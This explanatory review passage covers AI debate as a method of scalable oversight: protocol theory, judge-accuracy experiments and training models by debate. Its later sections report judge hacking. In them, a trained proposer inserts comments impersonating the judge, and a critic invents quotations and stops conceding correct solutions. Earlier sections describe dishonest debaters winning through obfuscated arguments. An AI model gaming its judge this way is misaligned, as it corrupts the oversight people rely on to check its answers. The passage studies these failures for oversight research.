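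A debater can also use up the opponent's turns with distracting evidence. In the model, the liar reveals an unlikely problem with the correct answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. Some problems take several turns to resolve. By raising enough problems, the liar can keep the honest debater from making the main argument.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the best strategy is to use the strongest ones, and it makes no difference who speaks first. But a short debate can still give the wrong result. Suppose one side has two arguments that each multiply its odds by eight, and the other has ten that each double its odds. Taken together, the evidence favours the second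 side by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. If each side can make only two arguments, the judge favours the first side by 64 to 4, also 16 to 1. The second side would need seven rounds to overtake the first.

This matters for highly uncertain questions, such as forecasts, where the right answer often rests on many weak considerations. Irving and colleagues noted that their debates are short because a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, and that this rule makes little sense when no single point was meant to be decisive. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They wanted to see experiments before relying on this.

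Kovařík and Carey also offer a way to detect some bad debates. If changing the speaking order greatly affects who wins, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a bad debate can still pass this check. In the example with two strong arguments and ten weak ones, both orders give the same wrong result.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob won the dispute over the invoices because he could add them up himself. Suppose instead that Alice presents an argument with 1,024 steps, each of which takes a lot of work to check. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can still ask Alice to divide the argument in half ten times, but he has to guess each time which half contains the error. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the faulty step. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and decides for Alice. Bob would need about 3,000 separate debates to have a 95%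 chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Their project sought a method that would favour the correct answer whenever a model can efficiently find it. The method should need only "a tractable number of human judgements" (quoted from the BlueDot Narrated podcast's recording of the post) and a reasonable amount of computation by the model. Debate falls short of this goal if a model can find the right answer but can't find the flaw in an argument for the wrong one.

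The problem emerged in experiments with people. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Barnes had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. She found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but there was one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would be able to point to it.

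No simple instruction to the judge solves this. If the judge accepts every argument the opponent can't find a mistake in, a liar can win by making the argument complicated enough. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, a debater can defeat any long, correct argument by making the same complaint.

Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty in 2018. They proposed that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who would win a board game, Alice could say that 100 moves are too few to settle it. She and Bob would then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob failed to win within 100 moves, Alice would have proved her point. Without the requirement to show justification, every debate could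 end in "nobody knows". But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no comparable demonstration.

The problem affects the proposal to use debate when a model's answers scatter. Scattered answers may mean the model can't work out the question reliably, in which case neither debater may be able to tell where an argument goes wrong. Using one model for both sides, as most systems do, probably makes this worse, because the two copies are likely to miss the same errors. Debate has a better chance of working if the answers scatter because the model makes occasional slips that it can recognise when someone points them out.

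### Rules for debaters with limited ability

Later theoretical work has tried to keep the guarantees of debate without assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. It suits problems like the invoices, where the debaters can carry out the whole calculation step by step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this solves the problem of limited computing power, but only for a restricted class of problems. It does not help with an argument that is too large for either debater to work through.

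Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, covers more problems. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The method avoids obfuscated arguments if the breakdown is stable, meaning a few small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. An argument with 1,024 essential steps is not stable, because one wrong step invalidates it.

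Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the 2025 guarantee. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the method could still fail on a particular one. It also ensures only that the estimator has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy the prover might adopt, and that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. In October 2026, they published a protocol for the same class of problems. Under this protocol, honest play wins on every question, whatever the opponent does.

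In the new protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too delicately on the smaller claims, and he wins if he can show it. Otherwise, he picks one of them at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Alice then has to defend that claim in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the claim that remains.

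Suppose both sides agree that a statistical method is justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice claims that 66 papers meet this standard. If the method is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob then has at least a 26% chance of catching a false claim by checking one of the 66 papers at random. If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of catching it could be as low as 2%. He would then object that her argument is too sensitive to error.

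Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. In their version of the example, where two-thirds of a large set of papers support the claim, ρ is 4, and Bob catches a false claim at least one time in four. If the debate has d levels, he traces the error to the bottom with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be practical during training, but most systems run only one debate per question.

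The protocol does not help with the argument that has 1,024 essential steps. At each halving, both halves have to be right, so Bob's random choice leads towards the error half of the time. Here ρ is 2 and d is 10, so the chance is again 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no protocol can do better than ρᵈ if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people about individual claims without assuming anything about how their answers are related.

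| Approach | What the debaters must be able to do | What the problem must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Anything, without limits on computing | In PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Work through the calculation | Small enough for the debaters to do so |
| Prover-estimator debate | Play with limited computing power | Divisible into parts so that small errors don't overturn the whole |
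| Instance-optimal protocol | Play with limited computing power | The same as for prover-estimator debate |

Stability is not enough either. In an online comment on the requirements for a protocol of this kind, Irving also lists compactness and "A-provability", which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without this last requirement, a designer could rewrite a problem in a redundant mathematical form, so that no single claim mattered much. The result would technically be stable, but Alice might not know how to answer the new claims.

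The protocol published in October also needs both sides to agree at the start on how the smaller claims support the larger one, and a judge who answers the final question correctly. The agreed rule is natural for a majority of published papers, but harder to find for many disputes in philosophy, where people disagree about which considerations count and how much. The proofs don't cover ways of winning that bypass the argument, such as breaking into the computer that runs the judge.

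### Yudkowsky and Irving on supervising stronger systems

In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving discussed these prospects for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) contains the text. Much of the discussion was about scalable oversight, which Irving and colleagues had proposed debate to achieve. Yudkowsky began by saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align systems far more capable than people. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

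The disagreement is about more than debate, but it affects how far the theoretical results can be relied on. If Yudkowsky is right, better protocols may come too late, or the institutions that train AI systems may fail to use them properly. Irving is more hopeful about this kind of research. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that theory can reveal obstacles that do not yet appear in experiments and help AI companies choose among many possible training methods.

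Irving nonetheless considers the problem unsolved. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies should already be slowing down, that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, and that no current method of scalable oversight is certain to work for much stronger systems. In the online comment, he said that most experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from published results is little reassurance.

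Current models also struggle with the long exchanges that give debate its theoretical power, such as the ten rounds Alice and Bob needed to find one wrong invoice. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens of points, but Irving said in the interview that models debating each other lose accuracy after a few turns.

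## Does hearing both sides help a judge?

Researchers test this by comparing judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy alone or with a single consultant. The experiments below did not train the debaters, who were people or prompted models. The effect of debate on accuracy ranges from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25. Much of this variation seems to depend on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't, and on whether the judge can check it.

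### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Most early tests used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had some people write arguments for rival answers and others judge them, first with one turn per side (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*) and then, in a follow-up, with two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

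The first clear success came in 2023, when Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge. Most of their 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Under the scoring formula described earlier, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the −1 a judge would get by immediately giving each answer 50%.

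The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also less convincing than people when defending a wrong answer. Judges still found the right answer 87% of the time when the consultant defending the wrong one was GPT-4, but only 60% when it was a person. A weak debater can therefore make debate look less helpful than it is and consultancy look more helpful.

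Khan and colleagues got better results from models in 2024. For their main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second prompt selected the most persuasive. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, mainly because the consultants got better at defending wrong answers.

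The human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. A system could use a threshold like this to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to an expert.

But a debate about a hidden text is partly a way of searching it. Judges in this experiment did best when debaters could only quote, which suggests that much of the gain came from finding the passages rather than arguing about them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested three tasks with hidden texts and a wider range of judges. Debate beat unaided answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. Debate is therefore a poor substitute for reading a document that contains the answer, if the judge has time to read it.

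### When everyone sees the same question

The same researchers also used five tasks with no hidden text, covering school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, university exams and graduate-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The difference between judging with debate and answering unaided varied by judge. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect.

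| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and had little to learn from them. The other two judges are closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and debate helped them slightly or not at all.

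Debate beat ordinary consultancy on these tasks, but the results were closer in open consultancy, where the consultant could choose its answer. The judge was then about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy in the two open settings was about equal for the strongest judge, but weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

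The choice between consultancy and debate depends on how the verdicts will be used. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, and so reaches about 77 correct verdicts but accepts about 14 wrong answers. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, and so reaches about 75 correct verdicts but accepts only 8 wrong answers. Someone who wants the most correct verdicts would choose consultancy, but someone using the verdicts to train the model might prefer debate, because each wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat a mistake.

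The researchers also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by interpreting the question in its favor. A debater can therefore find the other side's error and still lose, either because the judge cannot follow the correction or because the question is ambiguous.

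### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tried to predict when a debate would help. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They gave every model the problem and the proposed answer. They compared open consultancy with the proposer-critic debate described earlier, using one model as both proposer and critic and a weaker model as the judge.

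They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, FP the number of times the judge wrongly gave it, and FN the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all, accuracy is 74%. The F1 score is 0.85 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.43.

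| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% and 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% and 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
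| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more right answers. The critic could point to an input that made a program fail, or to an example grid that the proposed rule did not fit, and the judge could then check the objection.

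The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairings benefited from debate. Qwen3.5-35B's debates did not help its judge, even though it solved 13 percentage points more problems than the judge did. Debates by Qwen3.5-122B helped a great deal with a lead of only 9 points. In all five pairings, the models were better at checking answers than at finding them, so this alone is not enough for debate to help.

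Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. The judge must also check the criticism rather than summarise it as testimony.

The researchers measured checking by reviewing samples of verdicts and noting whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did this in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing a consultant but only 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges work through problems themselves less often.

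Telling a judge to check isn't a reliable remedy. The standard prompt for the programming task required the judge to work through an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overruled correct answers. Removing those instructions raised its score with a consultant and cut the advantage of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspected that weak judges were replacing a debater's good reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

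Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. A second consultant was no substitute for the critic. When Elasky and colleagues tried double consultancy on the programming problems, it made no significant difference for the larger judge and lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points. One answer and one independent criticism may therefore be enough for a single verdict.

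Rebuttals matter much more in theory, since the debate over 1,024 invoices needed ten exchanges to reach the error. But on the programming and grid tasks, the critic could usually name a specific fault immediately. It is still unclear whether rebuttals would help on problems where the fault is harder to isolate.

The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show which condition matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. The conditions are best treated as a hypothesis, which a designer can easily test before setting up any debates by measuring how well the critic and the judge classify a sample of answers.

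### When judges already have an opinion

Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, who knew nothing about the answer beforehand, people asked about vaccines or climate change usually have a view already. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether a debate could still help such people, using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources.

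Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy slightly lowered it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with 448 sessions of each. The gap was widest among judges with mainstream views, who finished 15.2 points higher after debates than after consultancies. Their 6.9-point gain from debates accounts for only about half of that gap. Most of the rest came from a 7.5-point loss after consultancies, and a small part from a difference in starting accuracy. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not statistically significant. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and puts debate's overall lead at between 4 and 10 points.

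Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who began with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, but judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Debate protected correct beliefs better. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

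Debate was less effective at correcting mistakes that judges were confident in. Judges who were wrong with 40% confidence or less changed to the right answer in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who were wrong with at least 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of these confident mistakes, although the difference from debate could be due to chance. Someone with a strong false belief can find reasons to keep it in the arguments of the debater on their own side.

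Carro and colleagues studied a larger group of people with weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one exchange, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers first asked each person about the general topic so that roughly half would start with a false belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

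One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement argued that the government had restricted a working market, and pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent claimed that the government had only funded research and then given up, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules did not allow looking anything up, so a reader who didn't know about Concorde had to decide which story was more believable.

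Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who spoke with a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final figures differ by only nine points, and with groups this small, that gap alone could easily be due to chance.

The changes of mind are stronger evidence that the debates helped. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. If people had just been guessing again, those who started wrong and those who started right should have switched at similar rates. That happened with a consultant, where 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence by 16 points, compared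 with 10 for debate.

Much of the improvement came from people who began with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while everyone else's rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. Even after a debate, the first group was wrong more often than right.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The final accuracy was close to that of people questioned directly about the debate, but not significantly better than guessing.

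### Results with model judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to models. Most already knew many of the answers, so there was less room for improvement.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
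| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was no better than consultancy for this judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes changes in scores rather than final scores in its title. People gained the most but still finished at 57.6%, well below every larger model in the table. A designer who wants accurate verdicts on such questions would do better to use GPT-5.2 than a member of the public as the judge. The opposite could be true for questions whose answers the model has not already learned, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

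To create models with mistaken opinions, the researchers prompted half of the judges with a false general belief and half with a true one. Judges had to answer from that point of view but could revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As intended, accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Debate then raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant improvements. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true one.

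These results are weaker evidence about belief than those with people. A model that resists the evidence may just be following its instruction to play someone who is mistaken, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found the opposite pattern when it gave models detailed profiles of people with mainstream or sceptical views. Models with these profiles were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for models without a profile and 70.1% for people.

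### Panels of judges

A single judge can have an unusual blind spot, so it makes sense to use a panel of several. The panel's members judge a debate between two other agents instead of working out their own answers from the start, as a committee would. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining the judges' verdicts.

After the experiments, the researchers formed 72 groups of three human judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the 65.3% was the best result of any method they tried with people.

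Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. If three people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to 35.2%. Voting slightly strengthens whichever way the judges already lean, so the debate has to move most of them towards the truth before a vote can help.

Discussing the debate with each other did not make human judges more accurate. Judges chatted online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, then answered again. Their accuracy was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward, but their average confidence rose by five points. When a person instead deliberated with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

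Each panel had three or seven models as judges, with a majority of one for either the true or the false general belief, to test whether the minority gave way. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the deliberation. It fell most in panels where most judges started with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. When consensus wasn't required, accuracy hardly changed. Voting and weighted voting did slightly better, at 53.8% and 55.3%, though neither significantly improved on the same panels' accuracy before the debate.

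The judges tended to side with the majority. Those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time in ordinary deliberation and 54% when the panel had to agree. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a right answer in 16.5% of cases, while those with the false belief adopted a right answer in only 8.6%. This happened even though the judges with the true belief were more confident on average.

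By contrast, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, whose seven judges came from several models and had different demographic profiles. Judges whose view was in the minority adopted the right answer in 27.8% of cases when they had started with the false belief, and abandoned it in only 11.1% when they had started with the true one. The researchers varied the models and the profiles together, so the results don't show which of the two helped. They also did not test voting in mixed panels, which would take less computation than deliberation and might work just as well.

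Panels of seven judges, all copies of one model, were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any method. Copies of a model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and adding more copies does not correct them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with people and with hidden texts look less contradictory when their results are listed next to the debaters' advantage. In the next table, "alone" means the judge's accuracy without help or before the debate.

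| Experiment | Judge | Advantage of the debaters | Alone | With a consultant | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Hidden story, verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Hidden story, verified quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden story, verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
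| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Reference sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Wider general knowledge | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | A somewhat stronger model | 85% | 77% | 79% |

Judges gained most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked and a program verified their quotations. They gained less when they had to trust a citation or a debater's general knowledge. The questions differ in difficulty, so figures in different rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose. A debater who has read the story will know the answer better than a judge who hasn't, and a verified quotation is easy to check.

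Debate can help a judge that has all the information but less skill than the debaters, as it did on the programming and grid tasks. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts of the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model. The judge's score with a consultant rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after a debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge could find for itself most of the errors that the critic had pointed out to the weaker one.

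The gap in skill between the debaters and the judge can also be too large. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in 2026 both became less accurate after debates between much stronger models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best at an intermediate gap, where the judge has something to learn but can still follow the argument. Human judges don't quite fit this pattern, because they knew far less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited. One possible reason, which Kenton and colleagues raised in 2024, is that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so models may be unfamiliar with judging debates.

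Prior belief explains some of what remains. A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can be talked out of the right answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 was. A judge with a false belief has more to gain but may resist correction. These effects can cancel out in an average, so overall accuracy alone may hide both. No experiment has yet varied information, skill and belief separately on the same questions, which is necessary to measure how much each contributes.

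Debates about paradoxes and uncertain questions usually don't involve a document that only the debaters can read, so any benefit would have to come from a difference in skill between the debaters and the judge. Most multi-agent systems use one model for every role. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself on questions with no hidden text, it did worse than when it answered alone. A designer would probably need a judge that is weaker than the debaters, or at least different from them, and would still have to explain why the debaters' model shouldn't answer the question itself. The main reason would be that nobody trusts that model to answer honestly, which is a problem of oversight rather than accuracy.

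## What happens when debaters aim to win over the judge?

The debaters in those experiments were not trained on the verdicts, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses, each response gets a score called a reward, and a program adjusts the model to write more responses like the high-scoring ones. If the reward is a judge's verdict, training reinforces whatever persuaded the judge, which may be a sound proof or just a confident tone.

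Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. When the score comes from a judge, researchers also call it judge hacking. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but accepts 80% of wrong ones if they end with "this result is well known". If a model solves half of its problems, the judge accepts 60% of its solutions. Learning to solve every problem would raise that to 90%. Adding the sentence would raise it to 85%, and is much easier to learn because the same sentence works on every problem.

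The argument for training with an opponent is that a critic could tell the judge that the sentence proves nothing. But the critic is also rewarded based on the judge's verdicts, so it may learn its own tricks for making the judge reject correct solutions. Debate could therefore reduce judge hacking or add a second source of it.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary school students. A single model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, called the policy, played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

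In each training game, the proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a short criticism of it, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Training updates the policy using games from both roles but never changes the judge.

During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model in two other ways. One had no critic, so the judge voted on the solution alone. The other ignored the judge and rewarded the model whenever its final answer was correct, which gave a rough upper limit on how much the model could improve from a judge's votes.

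After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. Lying is a bigger problem when a system debates a paradox or an uncertain question for a user, because the judge's verdict determines the answer and a lie that persuades the judge makes it wrong.

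### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

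| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds roughly steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That figure is rough because Kenton and colleagues did only one training run with correct answers, compared with three without a critic and four with one. The steadiness after the peak is more useful than the two-point lead, because a developer can stop at the 72.6% peak only by checking solutions against known answers, and a developer with those answers would train on them directly.

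To see whether the judge was losing its grip, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, its approval rate has risen from 72% to 96% but the coefficient has fallen to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

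In a further test, the researchers cut the number of training problems by 80%. The model trained on correct answers then did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's votes lost much less of its reward on them. This suggests that models learn such tricks so readily because a phrase that fools the judge can work on nearly every problem, whereas a mathematical method may apply to only a few.

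The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Judge hacking became faster, but adding a third turn, in which the proposer answered the critic, brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from this rebuttal, which fits Elasky and colleagues' null result for rebuttals. An extra turn may help mainly when the judge can't do much checking itself.

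In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer responded with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the rebuttal seemed to bring the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

Another experiment began with a proposer prompted to give wrong answers. Training with a critic overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Training without a critic had the same effect, so the pressure to win was probably enough to override the instruction. An instruction in a prompt is also easier to override than a deceptive habit learned in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues left such habits for later work.

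### When the critic takes over

The main results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with the limit varying by run. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every game, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is the probable default when models train by debate without restrictions on the players.

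The word limits didn't make the critic honest, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it nothing. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, it used bold type and more emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

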